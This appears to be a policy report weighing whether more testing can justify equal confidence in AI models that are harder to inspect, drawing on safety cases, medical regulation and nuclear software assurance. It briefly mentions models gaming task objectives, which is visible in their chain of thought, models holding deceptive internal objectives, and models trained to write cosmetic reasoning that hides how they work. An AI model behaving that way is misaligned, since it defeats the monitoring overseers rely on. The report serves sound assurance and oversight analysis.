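# Whether extra verification effort can equalise confidence in hard-to-interpret AI models

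## What confidence in a model's safety means, and what inspection adds to it

Developers test artificial intelligence models before releasing them, and outside auditors and government institutes now do some of this testing too. A test shows how a model behaves on a chosen input. With some models, evaluators can also examine how the model arrives at its outputs, either in its internal computation or in the reasoning text it writes before answering. With others, they can see little beyond the outputs. Suppose two models pass the same tests with the same scores, but evaluators can inspect only one of them. Do both deserve the same trust? If not, would more testing of the model they can't inspect justify equal trust in it?

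Most leading language models still reason in ordinary language, in a text called the chain of thought. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) expect that decisions about whether a capable system is safe to deploy may come to depend on people or programs reading that text. DiffusionGemma, the model they studied, does a larger share of its work out of sight, so the two kinds of model can now be compared in practice.

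In this report, inspection means gathering evidence about how a model reaches its outputs, from its internals or its written reasoning. Black-box testing means judging a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. White-box access means access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour) and activations (the values it computes while processing a particular input). A model is opaque if it is harder to inspect than the model it is compared with, so opacity comes in degrees.

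### Why a model can be hard to inspect

A model may be hard to inspect because the developer refuses access, because its design keeps much of the computation out of any form that people can read, or because everything is accessible but nobody yet knows how to interpret it. These obstacles have different remedies, and granting access removes only the first.

According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), external evaluators can often only query a model and read its outputs, sometimes with its chain of thought, and they get days for the work when they would want weeks. How much they see depends on the developer's discretion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also notes. Such a model is much more opaque to the auditor than to the company that made it. Developers can give auditors more access without handing over the weights. In *Black-Box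 Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe "de facto white-box access", in which auditors can run any analysis on a system but cannot copy its parameters.

Permission to inspect a model doesn't help if its design hides the computation. DiffusionGemma, a text model from Google DeepMind, is a fairly mild example. An ordinary language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and people can read each token as it appears. DiffusionGemma starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly. Each revision passes draft tokens to the next, along with long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret. Engels and colleagues work at Google DeepMind and could alter the model's internals freely, but they still had to find out whether its intermediate states were readable. They found they could reduce the numbers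 to a few candidate tokens for each position without hurting the model's benchmark scores. When they kept only the candidates above a small probability, most were guesses at the final text at that position or a nearby one.

A design that looks opaque can prove more readable after some work. One measure of opacity is the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through a state people can read. DiffusionGemma's chain is 28.6 times as long as its conventional counterpart's if the intermediate states count as unreadable, but 1.1 times as long if they count as readable. Engels and colleagues warn that this favourable result depends on particular choices in the model's architecture and training.

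Other designs have much greater opaque serial depth, a measure that comes from *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the measure to single out a proposed design called the full-bandwidth transformer, which can keep feeding unreadable internal states back into itself across the whole length of the text it is working on. A developer can work out the depth before training starts, from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment, so a company can foresee this kind of opacity and choose or decline it.

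Some models are hard to explain even though anyone can download them, weights included. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. A large model has billions or trillions of parameters and represents information across many neurons at once, which makes it hard to say which part is responsible for what. Further research may solve this problem, but a developer cannot solve it by granting more access. The same report lists withheld information as a separate problem, one that would remain even if the science were complete.

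An older article, *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, which deals with systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, divides opacity slightly differently, into corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from machine learning itself. Illiteracy matters less where the evaluators are specialists. For the present purpose, the third kind needs splitting into opacity that comes from a model's design, which a company can decide to change, and opacity that comes from the lack of a science of interpretation, which a company cannot simply decide to fix.

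The purpose of extra tests depends on why the model is hard to inspect. If the developer is withholding access, the tests substitute for access it could provide immediately, and a regulator can fairly ask why it does not. If the obstacle is the model's design or the state of the science, the developer has no such access to give, and the regulator can demand more tests or a different model, or keep the model off the market.

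### What evaluators learn when they can look

Models vary widely in how inspectable they are. The most inspectable are simple by design, such as a scoring formula with a few terms or a short list of if-then rules. A person can follow every step and sometimes check every case. In conventional software, an argument that a system contains no defects may be credible for small systems that engineers have analysed heavily, but no large language model is close to being this inspectable.

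Researchers can at best partly understand the internals of large neural networks. They can sometimes connect a pattern of activations with a concept or a behaviour, but Bengio and colleagues caution that the techniques require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead if used wrongly. It seems reasonable to treat the discovery of a dangerous mechanism as strong evidence and the failure to find one as weaker evidence, because most of the network remains unexplained.

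Reading a model's chain of thought is different from inspecting its weights, and an evaluator can do it without knowing anything about them. Reading it is still useful. Engels and colleagues note that some misbehaviour, such as gaming a task's objective, frequently shows only in the reasoning text, and that monitors who can read the text do much better than those who cannot. But the text is itself a model output, so an evaluator can understand all of it and still be wrong about why the model acted. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) distinguishes a verbal explanation from causal evidence about the underlying computation, and warns against treating the explanation as reliable evidence that a model is interpretable.

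### Confidence is not the failure rate

Comparing how much trust two models deserve requires a common measure. Engineers who assess safety-critical software use confidence, which is the probability, given the evidence, that a stated safety claim is true. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, separate two kinds of uncertainty. A failure rate expresses uncertainty in the world, since nobody knows beforehand which inputs will make a program fail or when those inputs will occur. Confidence expresses uncertainty in the assessment, since the evidence for a stated failure rate may be thin and the assumptions behind it false.

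Confidence in a model's safety is the probability that a safety claim about it is true, given the assessor's evidence. For example, an evaluator might be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. If the evaluator runs more tests and sees no failures, their confidence rises, but the model's failure rate stays the same. A developer who has studied the model's internals and an auditor who can only query it can have different levels of confidence in the same claim, and both can be reasoning correctly.

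Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a weather forecaster as an analogy. A forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow can add that she is 95% confident if such forecasts have failed 1 time in 20. The 95% describes her forecasting, not the weather. The analogy also shows that a developer can make a bold claim ("poses no cyber risk") with low confidence or a modest claim with higher confidence. Two confidence figures are therefore comparable only when they are about the same claim.

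Small doubts can outweigh an excellent failure rate. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright show this with a worst-case calculation. Let *y* be the claimed failure rate and *x* the probability that the claim is false. In the worst case a system that meets the claim fails at exactly the rate *y*, and a system that does not meet it fails every time. The chance of failure at the next use is then at most

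*x* + *y* − *xy*.

Suppose an operator needs the chance of failure to stay below 1 in 1,000, and the evaluator has an argument that it is 1 in 10,000. The evaluator then needs 99.91% confidence in the argument. At 90% confidence, the formula allows a chance of failure of about 10%, and the claimed 1 in 10,000 barely affects the result. The formula assumes that if the claim is wrong, the system fails on every use. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this is harsh, because few faulty systems do. A milder assumption, for instance that the claim is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, would give a lower figure but is harder to defend, presumably most of all for a system that nobody can inspect.

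The effect appears outside the worst case too. Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 specialists to judge a safety function in a nuclear case study. Three assigned it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it failed less than once in 100 demands, yet their judgements implied an average failure rate of about 1 in 100, because their remaining 10% of doubt covered much higher rates.

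Developers in safety-critical industries set out such claims in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends them for the most capable AI systems. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse, with just seven components that all had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component. They add that an argument with several independent lines of support for the same claim might give higher confidence.

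Evidence in a safety case can come from how a system was developed, as well as from tests or inspection. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for frontier AI because they tend to call a system safe on the grounds that the developer found nothing wrong with it at deployment. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test flights succeeded. Some evidence about development, such as a record of what the developer filtered out of the training data, exists even for a model whose internals nobody can read. Verification effort, meaning all the resources spent on evaluating, testing and assuring a model, can go into this evidence as well as into more tests.

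### How inspection changes the starting point

Traditional assurance relies on inspecting a system's internals because testing alone would take too long. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with commercial aircraft, where a critical failure should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. With no other information, a failure-free run gives only even odds that an equally long run will follow, so testing by itself would take around 115,000 years. Engineers avoid this by first examining the design and construction until they have good reason to think that the system contains few faults or none. If they are 95% confident of that, the same failure-free run supports a prediction covering a period about ten times as long. Testing is then a search for the faults that remain after examination has made them improbable.

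Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for today's AI, whose behaviour developers arrive at by experiment, and they would rather guard it with simpler systems around it. Partial inspection might still move the starting point somewhat, but how far has to be tested, and sometimes it doesn't move it at all. In *Pando* (2026), researchers planted a known decision rule in each model and trained some models to explain themselves truthfully, some to cite an irrelevant rule, and some to give no explanation. If prompting alone draws out a sufficient description of the rule, a black-box evaluator can do as well as one with any white-box tool, so inspection is useful where a model's answers and explanations leave something out.

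### Models A and B

Two hypothetical models with illustrative numbers make the comparison precise. Each may have a hidden fault, meaning a dangerous disposition that ordinary use and tests seldom reveal.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can see | They have inspected it | It is opaque |
| Chance of a hidden fault, before any tests | 1% | 10% |
| Tests that show the fault, if it is present | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

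This comparison assumes that the tests resemble real use, that a faulty model cannot tell the two apart, and that a model without the fault meets the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 uses. A model with the fault then fails about once in 1,000 uses, which is ten times too often to meet the claim. Before any testing, confidence in the claim is 99% for A and 90% for B.

Opacity did not cause a fault in B. Both models may have started with a 10% chance of having a fault, and an inspection that catches ten out of eleven such faults, with no false alarms, would lower that chance to 1% for a model that passes. In practice, such percentages would come largely from expert judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, expect such judgement to remain important because much of the uncertainty about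 software comes from what assessors do not know.

Identical treatment equalises effort by giving A and B the same tests, budget and pass mark. Compensatory treatment gives B more verification effort, so that confidence in B ends up equal to confidence in A. An evaluator cannot equalise both effort and confidence when confidence in B starts lower, because the same clean test record multiplies each model's odds of being safe by the same factor, so B's odds remain lower.

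People mostly take one of three positions on how to verify opaque models. Some hold that every model should have the same tests, budget and pass mark, regardless of how much of its inner workings can be seen. Others would test an opaque model more, until the evidence supports as much confidence in it as in an inspected one. A third group denies that testing can replace inspection at all. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) supports this view with a theorem that a reliable model and a compromised one can give identical results on every check of their predictions.

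## The case for testing every model in the same way

People who favour identical treatment start from the harm a system can do. A patient who gets the wrong dose suffers just as much whether the model that recommended it was easy or hard to inspect. On this view, an evaluator should measure how a system behaves in the job it will do, and hold every system in that job to the same external standard. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, makes a similar argument about government decisions. Agencies already owe people an explanation in ordinary language, and the contributor would keep that duty unchanged when software helps make the decision. The agency then stays fully responsible, however it reached the result.

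Equal tests also keep results comparable. Suppose evaluators give one model 1,000 attempts at a task and an opaque model 4,000, and each fails about once in 1,000 attempts. The opaque model will fail around four times and the other around once. Dividing failures by attempts corrects for this if the attempts are random. But there is no simple correction when testers are hunting for failures, because a team with four times as long will try things the other team never got to. Someone comparing the two reports couldn't easily tell whether a model was worse or had just been tested more.

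### Approving a use instead of a model

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) give a detailed version of this position in *The Open-Box Fallacy*. They accept that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internals, produces evidence that matters for deployment. But they argue that it is a fallacy to make that evidence the decisive condition for deployment, because people can do without it when they can check the outputs independently, and it isn't enough when nobody monitors the system or answers for its mistakes.

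Konrad and colleagues argue, in part, that a model's ability is too uneven across tasks for anyone to approve the model in general. They cite a field experiment in which management consultants worked with and without AI. The AI improved their work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Konrad and colleagues conclude that authorisation should be for a particular use. An authority might accept a model for low-stakes drafting and prohibit the same model from diagnosing patients on its own. Whoever builds the model into consequential work would be responsible for verifying it there.

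Supporters of uniform testing also point out that societies have long relied on experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A hospital needs evidence that a surgeon is competent in a defined role, a way to monitor her results, someone to hold liable, and a procedure for withdrawing her licence, but it doesn't need to understand how she thinks.

These two arguments are in slight tension. An examination is informative about a surgeon partly because examiners know from long experience which human abilities tend to go together. If a model can do one task well and fail at a similar one, passing the same examination is weaker evidence about whatever the examination didn't test. Narrowing the approved use helps, but cases still vary within that use, so much depends on monitoring. Monitoring and revocation work best where early failures are survivable, and offer less protection against a hidden fault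 that could do irreversible damage the first time it appears.

### Six requirements and a minimum rule

Konrad and colleagues turn their position into a reporting standard, Verification Coverage, which has six components. For a deployment *d*, each component *v*<sub>i</sub>(*d*) is 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

VC<sub>min</sub>(*d*) = min(*v*<sub>1</sub>(*d*), …, *v*<sub>6</sub>(*d*)).

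One zero is therefore enough to withhold authorisation. Six ones allow the responsible institution to consider the deployment but don't oblige it to approve.

Their grades for medical AI in the United States can serve as a worked example. They grade each component high, medium or low, but the formula takes only 0 or 1, and they give no rule for converting the grades. The last column below counts "low" as absent (0).

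| Component | What it asks | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | How much real use falls inside the approved use? | High | 1 |
| Verifier Strength | Can anyone check the outputs, by proof, observation or institutional review? | High | 1 |
| Monitoring Maturity | Would anyone detect failures and drift after release? | Low | 0 |
| Accountability Clarity | Is a named party responsible? | High | 1 |
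| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Medium | 1 |
| Revocation Readiness | Do triggers and procedures for withdrawal already exist? | Medium | 1 |

An average with equal weights would give a respectable 0.83, but the minimum is 0 because monitoring is the weak component. A review that Konrad and colleagues cite found a prospective study for post-market surveillance for only 62 of 692 approved AI devices. A regulator who required such a study for each device would have blocked about nine in ten of them.

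Konrad and colleagues also grade credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice. Each has at least one low grade, so if the grades are converted this way, none of the five sectors would currently pass. Konrad and colleagues intend the grades to diagnose the surrounding institutions, with the weakest component showing what to repair next. A particular deployment could do better than its sector.

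The same six questions apply to opaque and inspectable models. The minimum rule also limits how far extra verification can compensate for opacity, because strength in one component can't offset the absence of another. A developer who ran ten times as many tests on an opaque model could still fail for lack of a monitoring plan, as could a developer who had explained every circuit in the network.

But the rule still allows compensation within a component. When an assessor judges whether anyone can check the outputs, more tests might make up for missing inspection. "Sufficiently documented" doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and an assessor might reasonably want more from an opaque model before entering a 1. The high grade for Verifier Strength in medicine rests partly on guidance about whether a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation.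 That is close to a requirement to give reasons, which is usually harder for an opaque system to meet.

Konrad and colleagues concede more about deception. They accept that inspection is plausibly the most direct signal of deceptive internal objectives, and that it is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. They try to limit this concession by citing a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between the hazards researchers could detect in a model's internal representations and the model's behaviour in its outputs. They infer that understanding a model doesn't give anyone control over it. That seems right, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a model mainly needs to detect a fault, and can refuse approval without knowing how to repair it.

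### Whether running a model is enough

Shen (2022) claims in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting an AI system, and that the ability to run the system freely is both necessary and sufficient.

Shen treats a system as a fixed function from inputs to outputs. A user trusts it to fulfil a "contract", which specifies the inputs it will meet, the tasks by which to judge it, and a rule for what counts as success. The system's trustworthiness is then

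P(success on the contract | *B*),

where *B* is the available evidence about its behaviour. This is the engineers' notion of confidence, with the contract as the safety claim.

Shen next ranks levels of access to a model. At level 0 a person doesn't know the model exists. At level 1 they can run it only in a limited way, at level 2 they can run it at will, and at level 3 they can also see how it works. Assessing trustworthiness takes evidence about behaviour, which someone with level 2 access can gather by running the model on any input and any task. Level 2 is therefore enough, and interpretability, which comes only at level 3, isn't necessary.

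The argument that level 2 is necessary is less formal, and Shen limits it to "many real problems". Engineers may trust a very simple program after reading it, but they test complicated programs however carefully they have read them. Results in the theory of computation also show that some questions about some programs can be answered only by running them.

The sufficiency argument is valid if testers have unlimited runs, but Shen acknowledges that the effort can be enormous in practice. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains one unusual phrase, permission to try every input doesn't help much, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Many outside evaluators lack even level 2 access. Shen puts a researcher who uses a closed model through a rate-limited web app at level 1.

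Shen also lists benefits of interpretability, and the most relevant is that it needs less data. When researchers analysed one image classifier, they found that it used spoons to recognise pictures of chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows this can predict mistakes on pictures of sauce without spoons before collecting any. If inspection saves data, an evaluator who can't inspect a model needs more data to reach the same probability. Shen's argument therefore supports judging all models by their behaviour, but not giving them all the same number of tests.

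### Medicines that nobody can explain

Medicine is the most familiar precedent for trusting something without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood after decades of use. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't.

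*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to medical AI. It argues that regulators should rely more on well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices, and worry less about whether anyone can explain the system. This would have been stricter than existing practice, since most AI devices cleared by the US regulator at that point had only needed to show substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, usually without a clinical trial.

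They criticise explanations for which a developer keeps the black-box model for making predictions and fits a second, simpler algorithm to its outputs to supply the reasons. The second algorithm can't match the model perfectly, or there would be no difference between them. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a quite different explanation, and the explanation may give a doctor a false sense of understanding. If regulators require these explanations, they may also exclude the more accurate models in fields such as image recognition.

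These arguments have little force against examining a model's internals for faults, which differs from giving a doctor a simplified explanation of its outputs. Babic and colleagues also make an exception for software that helps decide which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. In that case they prefer a model that people can understand from the outset, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because a fair allocation needs rules that people know in advance.

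The comparison with drugs also has limits. A drug trial is persuasive when its participants and conditions resemble those of later use, and a drug can't tell that it is in a trial.

Mayo (2022), in *The AI/ML Wars*, quotes researchers writing in the *Lancet* who make the same case using acetaminophen, which trials have shown to be safe and effective even though there are still competing explanations of how it works. Mayo contrasts this with the view of Cynthia Rudin, who criticises attempts to explain black-box models after the fact. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Mayo favours trials where they are feasible but takes no side in the wider dispute, and doubts that a model's error rates are better tested simply because people can read the model.

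### Whether opacity deserves a double standard

Philosophers have argued over whether algorithms should have to be more transparent than people. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that human decisions have serious transparency problems of their own, and suggests that people demand too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent people are. A team of psychologists, whose work was reported in the magazine *The Psychologist*, similarly warned that stricter standards for algorithms that are inscrutable yet more accurate than people could harm social welfare. The magazine's writer added that "yet more accurate" is an important qualifier, and that somebody has to show in each field that the algorithms are more accurate.

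Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the case made by Zerilli and colleagues as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if it is, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the second premise, and there are good reasons to doubt it. It might be much easier to make a machine more transparent than a person, and a single faulty model can make the same mistake in thousands of hospitals at once, which no surgeon can do. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard outright and specify two kinds of situation that call for higher standards.

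This dispute compares machines with people, but it also matters to an evaluator choosing how to test and compare two models. If nobody gives a human expert extra examinations merely because her thoughts are hidden, opacity alone seems a poor reason to give a model extra tests. A defender of extra tests can reply that examiners know a great deal about how people fail and have no comparable record for a new kind of model.

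Ross (2022) recognises this difficulty in *AI and the expert*. Ross thinks opaque AI should be compared with specialists, since laypeople reasonably defer to doctors and engineers whose reasoning they couldn't follow. That deference is reasonable because institutions certify experts and revoke their credentials, and because independent experts often reach the same conclusion. But those institutions earned trust over a long history, whereas Ross describes society's experience with opaque AI as short and chequered.

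The expert analogy also favours transparent models more than its use in this debate suggests. Where a decision could seriously affect people's welfare, Ross would consider an opaque model only if no transparent process could do the task equally well, and only if the benefits outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone. The opacity must come from an inability to explain the model rather than an unwillingness to spend the resources. To establish trust in such a model, Ross suggests building several independent ones, with different architectures and training data, and checking whether they agree. Ross proposes this large extra verification effort because the model is opaque.

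### What a surcharge on opacity would reward

Some industries' rules already set stricter requirements for opaque systems. Someone who favours testing every model in the same way can object that the extra requirements give developers the wrong incentive.

Suppose a regulator doubles the required tests for any model whose reasoning people can't read. A developer could avoid the extra cost by building a model that evaluators can inspect, or by training a model to write tidy reasoning that has little to do with how it reaches its answers. If the second option is cheaper, the rule gives developers an incentive to make models that only look transparent. The regulator might then require fewer tests for a model that is just as opaque as before but harder to recognise as opaque.

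Giving opaque models extra tests can also let a faulty but interpretable model through. Suppose a testing institute can run 2,000 tests across two models, and the interpretable one has a fault that appears in one of every 500 tests on average. If the institute splits the tests equally, it has a 14% chance of missing the fault. If it moves 500 of the interpretable model's tests to the opaque one, that chance rises to 37%.

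Mayo recalls a real example of this danger, a model that researchers at Duke University developed to predict which chemotherapy would suit a breast cancer patient. Mayo doesn't think it would count as a black box in the AI sense, but it had "failed utterly to be well-validated", and its developers had left out data points that didn't fit. Doctors were already using it on patients. Shen similarly warns that a weak transparent model deserves less trust than a strong opaque one, and that a model that appears understandable can give people false comfort.

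The strength of this objection depends on how the extra testing is arranged. If the opaque model's developer pays for it, the readable model needn't be tested less. A regulator could also reduce testing only for models that pass an inspection shown to find planted faults, and not for models that merely produce readable text. Developers would then gain less from cosmetic reasoning. But the regulator would have to know how good the inspection method is, which is hard to establish for present models.

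### Equal tests and unequal confidence

The main objection to identical treatment is that it applies the same effort to every model, even though the evaluator knows more about some than others. In the earlier example, the inspected Model A had a 1% chance of a fault that shows in one test in 1,000, and the opaque Model B had a 10% chance. After each passes 1,000 tests, the evaluator can be about 99.6% confident that A is free of the fault, but only 96.1% confident that B is. B is still more than ten times as likely as A to have the fault, although both passed every test.

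Defenders of identical treatment can reply that every model only has to be safe enough, so equal confidence is unnecessary. A regulator can require enough tests for the most opaque model and apply the same requirement to the rest. If safe enough means 99.9% confidence, B must pass 4,708 tests without a failure, and the regulator could require the same of every model. Confidence in A would still be higher, at about 99.99%, but both models would meet the requirement.

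This reply works on its own assumptions, but it requires unnecessary tests. A needs only 2,311 clean tests to reach 99.9%, and the common rule makes its developer run about twice as many. With nine models like A and one like B, the common rule requires 47,080 tests, while a rule fitted to each model would require 25,507. The extra tests may be acceptable for the sake of a simple rule if each is a quick automated query, but if each takes an expert several days, they delay useful models and occupy scarce evaluators. The common rule also gives no reduction in testing to a developer who spent money on making a model inspectable.

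The regulator would also find it hard to set the pass mark without judging opacity. It had to estimate how likely a fault is in the most opaque model to arrive at 4,708. If a new design arrives and the regulator thinks it has an even chance of a fault, the number rises to 6,904 for every model, including those that evaluators understand well. If a fault never shows in any test the evaluators can devise, no pass mark will be high enough.

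A regulator might avoid the waste by fixing the required confidence at 99.9% and letting the number of tests vary. But that would be compensatory treatment, because B's developer would have to run about twice as many tests as A's to meet the same standard.

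## The case for testing harder-to-inspect models more

Supporters of compensatory treatment want to equalise confidence rather than effort. A person harmed by a model's hidden fault is no better off because the model was given the same tests as its competitors. Evaluators who can't inspect a model lack one kind of evidence about it, and on this view the developer should make up for the gap with another kind. The developer of the opaque Model B would have to keep adding evidence until evaluators were as confident in Model B as in the inspected Model A.

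Testing B more can be justified without believing that it is the worse model, because safety engineers already ask for more evidence when they know less. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) expect a more detailed argument and more evidence the more critical, novel and uncertain a system is. Opacity makes a system more uncertain, so this norm would apply to B even if its test scores matched A's.

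### Who pays for the missing evidence

If evaluators run no extra tests on an opaque model, users face a higher chance of an undetected fault. If a public institute runs those tests, taxpayers pay for them. The benefits of the opaque design go mostly to the developer, who may have chosen it because it is cheaper to run or performs better, or may be withholding access to protect a trade secret. It seems fair that whoever chooses an opaque design should also pay for the extra testing it needs.

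How fair it is to require extra testing depends on why the model is opaque. A developer who refuses access can avoid the extra tests at any time by granting it. A developer who picks an architecture that hides its computation has also made a choice. But if a model is opaque only because nobody yet knows how to interpret large neural networks, its developer is in the same position as every competitor. Evaluators still lack the evidence and may want more tests, but they can't say that the developer chose opacity over a readable alternative.

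Charging the developer for the extra tests also discourages opacity, as a pollution tax discourages pollution. Suppose an opaque design would save a developer £5 million over a model's lifetime, but would need £8 million of extra testing to match the confidence we have in a readable design. If the developer has to pay for the tests, it will build the readable model. If a public institute pays instead, the developer will build the opaque one to save £5 million, and society as a whole will lose £3 million. If the opaque design would save £20 million, the developer will build it and pay for the tests, a good outcome that a ban on opaque models would have prevented.

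The charge has to be large enough to affect how developers design their models. A company that expects to earn billions from a model won't redesign it to avoid a few million in testing costs, while a small company might have to give up on a useful design. Restrictions on use would probably deter a large developer more, because they cost it revenue. The charge also has to depend on what evidence is missing, not on whether the model's output looks readable. Otherwise developers will have an incentive to produce cosmetic reasoning, as defenders of identical treatment warn. If the regulator sets the charge this way, a developer can either pay for the tests or spend the money on making the model more legible.

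### Four currencies

A developer can make up for missing evidence with more tests or different kinds of test. A regulator can also ask for wider safety margins, or allow only a narrow use at first and extend it in stages. Tests can raise confidence in the model, whereas wider margins and narrower use reduce how much depends on the model without making it better understood.

Running more tests of the same kind helps evaluators find a rare fault if those tests can reveal it. If they can't, evaluators need a different kind of test. For instance, a team that has asked a model thousands of questions in a chat window might learn more by giving it software tools and watching what it does over several hours.

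A safety margin allows for the possibility that the evaluators are wrong. Suppose a developer will not release a model that scores above 60% on a test of dangerous chemistry. For an opaque model, it might lower the limit to 40%, so that the model could be 20 points more capable than its score indicates and still be within the original limit. The margin gives higher confidence in a more modest claim, but no extra confidence in the original one. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for uncertainty in their assessments, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. That commitment covers uncertainty in general, but a model that nobody can inspect seems to call for a larger margin.

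A regulator can compensate for lower confidence in B by limiting its use. After 1,000 clean tests, B is still more than ten times as likely as A to have the fault. If B handles about a tenth as many cases as A, the expected harm from the fault is roughly the same for both, although confidence that B is free of the fault remains 96.1%. Limiting use works for harms that add up case by case, such as wrong credit decisions, but much less well for a fault that could cause a disaster the first time it appears.

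Staged use can later raise confidence in a model, because early use in low-risk settings produces a record of how it behaves. Agreeing to start small isn't itself evidence, so a developer who accepts a narrow use and then applies for a wider one has to show what the narrow use revealed.

Regulators in several industries already accept some of these forms of extra verification, but they differ considerably in which forms they accept and what limits they set.

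### Nuclear safety systems

When an operator wants to rely on a computer to shut down a reactor in an emergency, inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use its guide, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), to judge whether the computer will work. ONR considers these systems usually too complex for traditional methods of assessing reliability. A second copy protects against hardware failures, which are mostly random, but software fails because of faults in its design, so a second copy given the same inputs may fail at the same moment.

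Without a robust justification, the operator therefore can't claim that the system will fail less often than about three times in every ten demands. To claim a lower failure rate, it has to make a two-part case. The first part, "production excellence", is evidence that the makers followed suitable standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. The second, "independent confidence building", is an examination of the finished system by people independent of the supplier, preferably using different methods, together with a review of the tests.

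ONR may ask for less of one part if the other is especially strong, but both have to be sound. An operator couldn't make up for carelessly written software just by testing it many times.

If the production record has weaknesses, the operator has to carry out "compensating activities" aimed at those weaknesses. For a minor gap, existing evidence may be enough. For example, if a manufacturer has no formal staff development programme, ONR says a review of the staff's qualifications might do. For a larger gap, the manufacturer might have to improve its design documents so that an assessor can trace each requirement through the development process.

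The operator can't count the same work twice. If it uses static analysis (examining the code without running it) to compensate for a gap in production and also wants static analysis to count as an independent check, it has to do the independent analysis in a suitably different way, for instance with another tool. If the independent checks turn up a significant number of faults, the operator has to correct them, go back through the production process to find out whether similar errors arose elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system.

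The closest nuclear counterpart to a closed AI model is a commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) "smart device", such as a sensor with a built-in microprocessor. Manufacturers make these devices for general industry and keep much of the evidence an assessor needs commercially secret. According to *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK* (Parkes, 2022), ONR still expects the operator's assessors to see this evidence, often under a non-disclosure agreement. The operator must make reasonable efforts to get the source code before it can propose a substitute.

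What ONR will accept if those efforts fail depends on how much safety relies on the device. Class 1 is the most demanding.

| Safety class | Lowest failure rate the operator can normally claim | If the source code is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Class 3 | 1 in 100 demands | The device may be acceptable with a broader set of checks, such as additional tests of the running device |
| Class 2 | 1 in 1,000 demands | Statistical testing may be appropriate, with a justification |
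| Class 1 | 1 in 10,000 demands | ONR names no substitute for analysing the code |

Statistical testing estimates how often a device fails by running it on a large random sample of realistic demands. For Class 2 devices, it can help make up for missing code. For Class 1, ONR's example list of suitable measures already includes both statistical testing and code analysis, so an operator without the code would have little extra to offer in its place. ONR is therefore most willing to accept tests in place of inspection where the least depends on the device. Someone can cite this precedent to argue that extra tests justify releasing an opaque model into moderately risky work, but it gives much less support to relying on such a model where a failure would be catastrophic.

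ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the lowest rate that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques, even with complete access and excellent evidence. Showing this by statistical testing with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. If a plant needs more protection, ONR currently expects a second safety system built from simple hardware.

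At the Sizewell B power station, for example, the designers needed the overall protection to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. They typically attributed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to the primary system and 1 in 10,000 to the secondary one. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million, but that is valid only if the systems fail independently, and the designers relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR notes that researchers still don't know how to demonstrate that two complex computer systems are independent. It may accept such a pair as a special case, after separate analysis.

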